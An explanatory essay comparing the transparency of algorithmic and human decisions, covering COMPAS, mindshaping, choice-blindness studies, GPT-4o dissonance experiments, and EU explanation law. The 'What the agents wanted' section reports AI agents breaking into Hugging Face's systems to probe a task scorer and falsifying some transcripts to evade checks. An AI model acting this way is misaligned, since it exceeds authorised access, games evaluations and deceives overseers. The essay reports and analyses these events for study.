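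### Could algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A recruiter accused of bias can usually name some other reason for rejecting a candidate, and may sincerely believe it. With an algorithm, an investigator can also examine the choices people made in building it, including what it should predict, which past cases it should learn from and what information it should receive about each candidate. If a company trained its model to predict whom its recruiters used to hire, an investigator can ask why it did not train the model to predict who did the job well. The investigator can also change a candidate's details and run the model again.

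Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these advantages don't come automatically. Companies would have to keep the data and a record of the choices they made in building the system, and investigators would need to see both and experiment with the system. Without such rules, discrimination can be at least as hard to detect in an algorithm as in a recruiter. The résumé experiments support both parts of this argument. Karvonen and Marks could link a biased outcome to a name in 63 individual cases, but they would have missed the bias if they had used only the simple prompts.

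But companies often refuse this kind of access. Bonezzi and colleagues open their paper with the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A judge sentenced him to six years, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend. Participants in the paper's parole experiment had to explain the same program. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis appealed on the ground that he could not find out how the program had reached its score.

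The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the score, and that the score had not determined his sentence. It also required such scores to come with written warnings to judges, including one that the formula is secret. But Loomis could not have learned from the inputs how much each one counted. The two sides disagreed even about how the program used his sex. Without revealing its formula, the company could have settled much of that dispute by rerunning his file as a woman's and reporting the new score.

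The judge said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and the court relied on his word. He was in effect reporting what had influenced him and what he would have done otherwise, and Ericsson and Simon thought people could not answer that kind of question from memory. He may have been right, but nobody could check by running his decision again without the score.

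## Whether stating a reason changes what the speaker does next

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) that giving a reason can change how a person decides later, so a reason that was wrong at first can become right. He argues that people who defend the equal opacity argument have overlooked this. In the Loomis case, the judge said that the COMPAS score had made no difference to the sentence. Nobody could rerun his decision to check, but the lawyers who heard him could hold him to what he said. If he later gave a similar defendant with a low score a much lighter sentence, they could ask him to explain the difference.

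### Describing a reason and committing to it

Peters distinguishes two functions of a self-report. A recruiter who says "I turned her down because she lacked experience" may be describing a state of mind she was already in. She may also be committing herself to treat lack of experience as grounds for rejection from now on. Philosophers call this second function mindshaping, a term Matteo Mameli introduced in 2001. Victoria McGeer had argued in the 1990s that people know their own minds partly because they make themselves fit what they say about themselves. Tadeusz Zawidzki later developed mindshaping into a general theory of how people come to understand one another.

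On this view, someone who says "I believe the bank is sound" takes on a role. Other people now expect her to say yes when asked whether the bank is sound and to disagree with anyone who says it isn't, and they will criticise her if she does neither. People learn from childhood to match their actions to their words, so her statement can come true because she made it.

Peters applies this to reasons. Suppose that shortly after rejecting the applicant, the recruiter hires someone with just as little experience. Her colleagues will accuse her of being inconsistent. They are unlikely to conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Peters thinks this reaction would be hard to explain if her statement had only been a description. Because she wants to avoid such criticism, she has a motive to give experience weight in future, even if something else caused the first rejection.

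He then goes further and infers that the reasons people give are mostly reliable, because people rarely have to criticise each other for this kind of inconsistency. This inference is the weakest part of the argument, because an inconsistency only becomes visible when someone compares many decisions. Kline and colleagues needed tens of thousands of made-up applications to find unequal treatment that no single applicant could have noticed. If a recruiter's colleagues don't complain, it may be because they have never seen her whole record.

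Peters also defends decisions that experts can't explain. A doctor may have learned explicit rules in training, practised them until they became automatic, and then forgotten them. Her intuition is opaque now, but it came from reasons that she and her teachers once examined. A program that learned from correlations in data has no such history. Peters concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way, so an expert's intuition may also come from a prejudice that nobody would defend.

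### When one program explains another

Peters contrasts people with systems in which one program makes a decision and another explains it. His main example of an explanation program is LIME, which makes many small changes to the input, records how the decision program responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to the responses. It then lists the features with the most weight, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" for a diagnosis of flu.

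Suppose a program predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and age and ethnicity are correlated in its data. The explanation program may report that a prisoner's age was decisive when the decision program used ethnicity. Because of the correlation, the explanation will still predict many decisions correctly. But it will stay wrong about the cause until a programmer notices, because the explanation program's output doesn't affect the decision program. A parole officer who cited age, by contrast, would be under pressure to start deciding by age.

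Programmers could let the explanation program control the decision program, but Peters thinks this would defeat the purpose of using a complex one. People use complex programs because they are accurate, and if a short list of rules determined the decisions, the rules alone would be enough. This assumes that simpler programs are less accurate, which Peters grants for the sake of argument while noting that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes it.

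Peters concludes that AI explanations can mislead when they take the form of human reasons. People are used to hearing reasons from speakers who will try to live up to them, so they may trust an AI system's reasons in the same way. Telling them that the system will make no such effort would correct the mistake, but it might also discourage them from using highly accurate systems. Peters infers this danger from how people treat each other's reasons, and he knew of no study that compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI systems, which is enough to refute the claim that people never are.

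### Choosing the other face

Some of Peters's evidence comes from follow-ups to the card trick with faces. In the first, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 2013) had 40 people choose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs. As before, the experimenter secretly swapped three of the chosen photographs and asked participants for their reasons. Participants then chose again from all the pairs, without any swaps.

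| First round | Chose the same face in the second round |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| Swap that the participant detected | 82.5% |
| Swap that the participant missed | 43.8% |

After a missed swap, people chose the face they had originally rejected 56.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% when there had been no swap. This is a large change, but 56.2% is too low to support Peters's claim that participants "kept selecting" the face they had given reasons for.

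Participants also rated the faces out of 10. Immediately after an ordinary choice, they rated the chosen face 1.49 points higher than the rejected one. After a swap, they rated the face they had originally chosen 0.35 points lower than the one they had rejected. At the end of the session, when they saw each face on its own, the originally chosen faces scored 1.2 points higher than the rejected ones in trials without a swap, but only 0.2 points higher in trials with one.

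A swap also gave people longer to look at the rejected face, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In a second experiment, 20 people looked at a rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They stuck to their original choice 78.3% of the time. Another 20 people, whose photographs the experimenter had swapped, did so only about 62% of the time. This suggests that familiarity can't explain the whole effect, although the groups were small.

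Everyone in the first experiment explained their choices, so it can't show whether giving reasons mattered or whether believing they had chosen the face was enough. It also took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the new preference would last. In a separate study of faces, Taya and colleagues found a change in the short term but none a week later.

### Political answers that moved

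In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), people at Lund University in Sweden used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all elementary school pupils. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a proposal now appeared to have disagreed. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant. The others also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

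Participants rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and then about a week later. The researchers ran the experiment twice.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 140 | 232 |
| Moved answers that participants accepted | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Accepted answers on the opposite side from the original, minutes later | 73% | 67% |
| The same, a week later | 41% | 47% |
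| Untouched answers on the opposite side, a week later | 12% | 17% |

A week after accepting a false answer, people who had explained it were still about 20 points from their original position on a 100-point scale, compared with about 10 points for people who had only read it out. This is the best support for Peters in either study, because it suggests that giving reasons has an effect beyond accepting the answer. However, people who talked longer about an answer they had accepted did not change their views more.

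Strandberg and colleagues favor the explanation that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they believe they have said before, much as they infer other people's. Someone who marked 75 and later saw a mark at 25 has conflicting evidence about her view, and if she weighs both marks equally, she will settle on 50. The average shift a few minutes after the false feedback was about this size. On this account, giving reasons would add more evidence for the false answer. The researchers also suggest that explaining a view to someone may work as a public commitment, as Peters's argument requires, but their design couldn't separate the two explanations.

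### Self-government or instability

About half the time, participants accepted an answer that the software had made up, and many still leaned that way a week later. They would have stuck to their first answers if they had governed themselves by their stated views. If a loan clerk's views are that easy to change, what he says today is a poor guide to what he will do after someone misreports his views to him.

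Johansson and colleagues reject the idea that the participants had no real views to begin with, because people almost always chose the same face again when nobody had interfered. Political answers were similarly stable when the software didn't alter them. Participants were also more likely to correct a false answer if they had been confident of the original, and after correcting it they showed almost no shift. So people's views seem fairly stable until they accept false evidence about what those views are. This is compatible with mindshaping, since people do adjust to what they think they have said, but they adjust to the record even when it is wrong.

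Peters's recruiter example requires a stated reason to influence decisions about new cases. Participants in these experiments went back to the same faces and the same proposals, so the studies showed only that a choice or an opinion lasted. Neither tested whether a man who says he chose a woman for her dark hair then favours dark-haired women in pairs he has never seen. Researchers could test this with the method Morris and colleagues used to recover attribute weights from choices. They could trick a clerk into defending a refusal on the ground of low collateral, then measure whether collateral counted for more in his next hundred decisions.

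### A language model with its reason in view

In a language model, the same network makes the decision and writes the reason, and the reason stays in the conversation. If the model refuses one loan and gives low collateral as the reason, and the user then pastes in a second loan file, that stated reason can affect the second decision. Within a conversation, a model therefore has the kind of feedback that Peters found missing from explanation programs.

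The reasons a model states normally stop affecting what it does when the conversation ends, because talking to a model doesn't change its weights. The reasons a clerk gives on Monday still influence the clerk's work on Tuesday. But if a bank gives the model each application in a new conversation, the model's earlier reasons don't affect later decisions unless the bank stores them and adds them to the prompt.

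Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether GPT-4o's later answers would become more consistent with something it had written. They based the experiment on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position, especially if they believe they were free to refuse. People who were ordered to write the essay can attribute it to the order.

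The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic in statistics. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. In some conversations they assigned the essay, and in others they said GPT-4o could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The second of their two studies used 900 conversations. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin.

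| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The essays shifted the ratings a lot even when the model had no choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may be partly a context window effect, in which favourable text makes more favourable text likely to follow. But they argue that such an effect would not depend on choice, and the gap in ratings between the two kinds of essay grew from 1.76 to 2.32 when the model was told it could choose. They also checked whether the model had written better essays when given a choice, and found that this didn't explain the difference. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

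The commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* disputes this. It reports that an essay's tone changed GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it, and argues that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers. The wording about free choice could be one such feature. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they never claimed the model was sentient and have new data against their critics' evidence.

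For Peters's argument, it matters less whether the model has a self than whether the effect depends on the model having written the essay. A person who commits herself is bound by her own reasons, not a stranger's. If GPT-4o moves towards any essay in the conversation, it is more like someone who agrees with whatever he read last. The effect was larger when the model appeared to have a choice, which is some evidence against this, but the experiment tested only opinions after an essay written on request. It did not test whether a model follows the reasons it has given for its own decisions.

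Other results give little cause to expect that stating a reason would reliably change what a model does next. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, ran cognitive dissonance tests on several models, which contradicted themselves and then rationalised at length. Peters's recruiter might do the same when her colleagues confront her, but she would have to face them again the next day.

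Plunkett and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained models to give reports that matched their behaviour. A developer could instead train a model's behaviour to match its reports, by collecting the reasons it gives and fine-tuning it on decisions that follow them. Those reasons would then influence its decisions in every conversation. But the developer would be the one enforcing them, and would first have to choose among them if the model cited collateral in one conversation and income in another.

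### The decision already made

Even a perfectly kept commitment can't correct a false explanation of an earlier decision. Suppose the clerk turned down an applicant because of her accent, told her she had too little collateral, and from then on judged every file by collateral. Later applicants would know how they would be judged. The first applicant would still have a false explanation, and if she raised more collateral because of it, she would have fixed something that hadn't caused the refusal.

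Peters acknowledges that people can't change the past. He judges explanations by how well they predict later decisions, a standard that John Zerilli, one of the philosophers he is answering, proposed for AI systems. By that standard the clerk's explanation is good, but it is still not faithful.

Keeping the commitment could also make the original error harder to find. An auditor who saw that collateral decided the clerk's later files might reasonably conclude that it had decided the first one too. In the photograph study, Johansson and colleagues knew which face each participant had chosen first, but someone who saw only the second round would have made a similar mistake, taking the participant's choice for a genuine preference in more than half of the missed swaps.

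## Whether machines should be more transparent than people

Peters's claim that people tend to live up to the reasons they give was a reply to the best-known academic version of the equal opacity argument. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) accused regulators of holding machines to a higher standard than people. One of their targets was a UK House of Lords committee, which declared in 2018 that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues objected that judges and lenders can't fully explain their decisions either, and that such a rule could keep AI out of the fields that would benefit most from it.

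The philosopher Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this argument but sets it out clearly:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as the people who make the same decisions.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So that worry is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues think people should have some legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they disagree with regulators about what the explanation should contain.

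The argument for the first premise draws partly on psychology and partly on how courts work. A judge who has decided what outcome would be fair may search the precedents until she finds some support for it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn her view of whether a witness was telling the truth, because only she watched the witness. Where the law leaves a decision to her discretion, the losing party can appeal only on narrow grounds. Even if she lists the factors behind a sentence and says how much each one counted, she can't say how her brain arrived at those weights.

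But people choosing homes could often report the weights they used, and so could models with planted preferences. The first premise is therefore too general to be simply true or false. Hill disputes the second premise and leaves the first unchallenged.

### Explaining by physics, design or reasons

Zerilli and colleagues base their case on a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain and predict what a thing does. From the physical stance, one uses physics and chemistry, so the loan network is a pattern of currents in a chip. From the design stance, one uses knowledge of how the parts work together, such as the network's layers and weights. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as an agent that does what makes sense given its beliefs and aims. A bank employee takes this stance when she says the network is trying to avoid losses and thinks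 people with little collateral won't repay. Dennett allows such talk about any system, conscious or not, as long as it reliably predicts what the system does.

People explain each other's actions this way all the time. Zerilli and colleagues imagine Mary, who stays in on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and wants to save for a home. A friend who asks why she stayed in instead of going out expects to hear only the reasons that mattered most, and a complete record of her neurons would be a worse answer. They argue that official decisions work the same way. A judge has more to consider than Mary, but she is also deciding what to do, and she has to explain her decision to litigants who are not neuroscientists. As far as they know, nobody has ever required a design explanation from a human decision-maker.

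For AI, they recommend explanations that do the same job. A car insurer's program could list how much a customer's age, experience and night driving raised or lowered her predicted risk of an accident. It could also show what would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Researchers can produce explanations like these by querying a program, without examining its inner workings.

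The comparison with judges is difficult because a judge's reasons serve two purposes. They show that the law supports the ruling, which an appeal court can check without knowing what moved the judge. They also tell the losing party what counted against him. A false reason can serve only the first purpose. If the bank refused an applicant because of her postcode, a sound argument about collateral does not tell her why she was refused. Reasons in terms of beliefs and aims may therefore be enough to justify a decision, but they explain it only if they are the reasons that led to it.

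### A crash that needed a design explanation

In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed, killing 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle in flight relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash to show that beliefs and aims can be the wrong level of explanation. Saying that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it leaves out what engineers most needed to know, that a single faulty sensor could produce that belief.

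Zerilli and colleagues could accept all this. Crash investigators and loan applicants need different explanations, because investigators want to prevent the next crash and an applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. Investigators also look for design explanations of human failures when they can get them, for example that a pilot had a stroke. Günther and Kasirzadeh similarly point out that when a neurological disorder makes a patient swear involuntarily, nobody would explain the swearing by saying that the patient wanted to insult someone. But they add that design explanations of people are often unavailable, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain produces beliefs and intentions.

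The aircraft's control system was also much less opaque than a neural network, because engineers had designed its rules and could read them. The crash shows why a design explanation is worth having, but it isn't evidence that anyone can get one from a trained network.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also use the crash to make an argument that is harder to answer. People choose how to build an algorithm and can rebuild it, but nobody chose how to wire the clerk's brain. The makers of an algorithm are therefore more responsible for what it decides than for what other people decide, and to meet that responsibility they need to know how it works. This is a reason for a double standard even if people and machines are equally opaque. They treat the double standard as a default that other considerations can override, for instance if it would stop people from using a powerful but opaque system that could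 lead to a breakthrough.

The best reply is that makers have less control over a network than this argument suggests. They choose its data, its design and what its training rewards, but the training program sets the weights. A bank also has some control over its clerks, because it selects, trains and supervises them. But that control isn't comparable to its ability to retrain a network.

Zerilli and colleagues set aside one important justification for a double standard, that algorithms could be more transparent than people, because to their knowledge nobody had argued for it. Kleinberg and colleagues argued something close to it in the same year, at least for discrimination. Researchers with access to a network's weights can also read, copy and alter the network far more freely than they can a brain. Anyone who thinks important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible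 will therefore often demand more transparency from a network than from a person.

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy in a footnote but don't develop the point. People have a right to privacy that machines lack. Even if a scanner could read the clerk's motives, most people would object if the bank scanned him after every refusal, but nobody would object on the network's behalf if the bank inspected it as often.

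### Systems that may have no reasons

Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every AI system has anything that could count as a reason. They imagine an image-recognition network that takes in 1,200 pixels and is good at detecting dogs. One of the numbers it computes along the way might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each *x* stands for the colour of one pixel. The number helps the network to detect dogs, but it doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for, such as a tail. It may be true that the network would have changed its answer if pixel 2 had been blue, but in the next picture the same pixel may make no difference. Since Dennett accepts talk of beliefs only where it reliably predicts behaviour, Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that it doesn't apply here. They call such a system a proper black box and think that people can explain its decisions only at the level of design.

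Design is an odd thing to appeal to, however. If nobody can say what the number stands for, its formula helps them understand it no more than a full list of weights would. Dennett's test also doesn't require every number inside a system to match a belief. Someone who says the network believes a picture shows a dog can predict its answer, which is enough for many purposes.

The objection does show that an explanation in ordinary words may only approximate what a network does. Zerilli later defended approximate explanations, which he considered good if they accurately predict a system's other decisions. Peters adopted this standard. An auditor can apply it to any system she can query, and to people who make enough decisions.

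The standard is weak because an explanation can predict most decisions and still fail for the people who most need it. Suppose a network refuses everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 40 live there and have little collateral, 50 live elsewhere and have plenty, and 10 live there and have plenty. "It refuses people with little collateral" correctly predicts 90 of the 100 decisions. The network refused the other 10 applicants solely because of their address, which the explanation leaves out. To catch this, the auditor has to choose files in which collateral and postcode would lead to different decisions, because the explanation is wrong about all of them.

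### A familiar kind of opacity

Hill's own objection is that the kind of opacity matters. Human decisions also come from hidden processes, but these evolved slowly, in similar environments, and differ little between people. People have long experience of the results of these processes. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals.

Hill takes an extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would choose to do that, however poorly she understood her own motives. In a more ordinary example, Hill expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways but thinks AI may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. He also wouldn't trust decisions to a new kind of human whose mind changed as fast as AI does and might be as indifferent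 to other people's concerns, so he isn't asking more of machines merely because they are machines.

The hiring experiments partly support Hill, because the language models' racial bias ran in the opposite direction from employers' and changed unpredictably with the prompt. But Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied greatly between companies, so human prejudice is less uniform than Hill suggests. It may also be less familiar than it seems, since people overestimate how well they understand judges and recruiters.

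Even if AI opacity is more dangerous, greater transparency may not be the best remedy. The bank could instead test its network on more files, let it make only small loans, or have people review its refusals. Zerilli and colleagues can also reply that they already allow for danger, because they hold that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. When critics object that one algorithm can make decisions that affect millions of people, they use this principle to reply that a supreme court does too. But in the loan case, the same principle would require more transparency from a network that handles every application than from any one clerk.

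### What the agents wanted

A recent investigation tests Hill's view. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, and it let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand the program that scored their tasks. OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

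The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. These showed why theft was not the best explanation. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built this check.

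Beliefs and aims therefore explained the agents' behaviour well, as Zerilli and colleagues would expect. The agents wanted to pass the test and had a false belief about how it worked. Wanting to pass is familiar from human students, but some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest, which is less familiar. Many of the agents were copies of the same model, so a tendency in that model could show up in hundreds of agents at once. The danger did not depend on AI systems being as diverse as Hill describes. The case therefore supports Hill's claim that AI opacity is less safe more strongly than his claim that it is less uniform.

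It also undermines another argument by Zerilli and colleagues. Critics had suggested that stricter transparency might be justified for algorithms because, unlike people, they can't lose their jobs or go to prison for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues replied that machines need no incentive to behave well because nothing can give them an incentive to behave badly. But a passing score seems to have given these agents an incentive to behave badly.

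The evidence about the agents' motive was mostly their own words. Chains of thought can omit what drove a decision, as the experiments with hints showed. The messages are better evidence in one respect, because the agents used them to coordinate and not just to describe what they were doing. But the agents also expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. The investigators found falsification, always small-scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

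The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that these included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk describes the AI analysis as "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. That is a serious weakness in an inquiry into motives, since a credulous system will tend to accept whatever reasons the agents gave.

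The inquiry also did not cover where the motive came from. OpenAI limited it mainly to one week in July and excluded earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to trace such motives back to the models' training, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. Detectives investigating a human conspiracy, by contrast, know roughly how people come to want money or revenge, but they rarely get a running record of what each conspirator was thinking.

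### What decision-makers owe the people they decide about

In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl defend transparency without relying on a comparison between brains and machines. They argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them due consideration, a duty that covers both what decision-makers know and believe and how they act. Relying on an opaque system can breach this duty. A bank manager who accepts the network's refusals without knowing what they depend on can't tell whether an applicant's perfect repayment record counted for anything, so he can hardly claim to have considered it.

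Here the duty falls on the manager, and he can breach it even if the network is no more opaque than a clerk. As defenders of equal opacity could point out, a manager who accepts his clerks' hunches is in the same position, but he could fix this by asking more of his clerks as well. Hill's second premise assumes that the transparency people now accept from each other is good enough, and due consideration gives a reason to doubt that.

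A better reply is that an accurate network may use more of an applicant's record than a tired clerk would. If it repeatedly predicts better who will repay, the manager has some reason to believe it uses the relevant facts. But good average accuracy doesn't show that it used the facts that distinguish a particular applicant. Zerilli and colleagues grant that if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a stricter standard for it would probably be justified, to get the best performance from it.

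### What the law requires

European law already requires explanations of automated decisions that it doesn't generally require of human ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in a recital, a non-binding passage that helps to interpret the law, so it was unclear how much a company had to reveal.

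A dispute over a phone contract settled part of the question. A customer in Austria, known in court as CK, was refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

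The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet did not have to disclose the algorithm, but it had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in the words of Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. A closed procedure can deal with any trade secrets that stand in the way, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court also suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

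This is close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommended, since CK gets an explanation in terms she can use rather than a description of the software. But the words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a plausible reason that played no part in the score would not be enough. The law requires judges to give reasons that support their rulings, and appeal courts check whether they do, but nobody normally checks whether those reasons led the judge to the ruling.

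Companies can't always avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, for example to decide whether to offer someone a contract. It may be hard to establish how strongly an employee drew on a score, because her account of what influenced her could be wrong.

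This difficulty applies more directly to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. If a decision significantly affects someone and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation that used the system must, on request, clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These include recruitment, credit assessment and the administration of justice (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Loomis case shows how such an explanation can depend on a judge's own account.

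| Who decides | What the person affected learns | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Reasons for the ruling | Whether the reasons support it, with little review of discretion or of views on witnesses |
| Jury in a common-law country | Usually only the verdict | Mainly the conduct of the trial, since jurors deliberate in private |
| Government official | Reasons, where the law requires them | Mainly whether the official made a legal error |
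| Automated system, under the GDPR | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Whether the explanation is accurate, if a court or regulator examines the system |
| Person using high-risk AI, under Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The system's output, but less easily how much the person relied on it |

People accept jury verdicts with little explanation, even when someone's liberty is at stake. One defence of this is that jurors have to justify themselves to each other. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even the empty one of having to make copies. Queuing for a photocopier is very different from deliberating on a jury, as they partly concede. They also cite a review suggesting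 that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors alike, although only judges normally have to write down their reasons.

It is not clear when people can start to use Article 86. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to Legal 500. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. Even then, Legal 500 notes, the Act will generally cover a high-risk system that was already in use only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its present loan network largely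 as it is may therefore never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86, though it may still have to under the GDPR.
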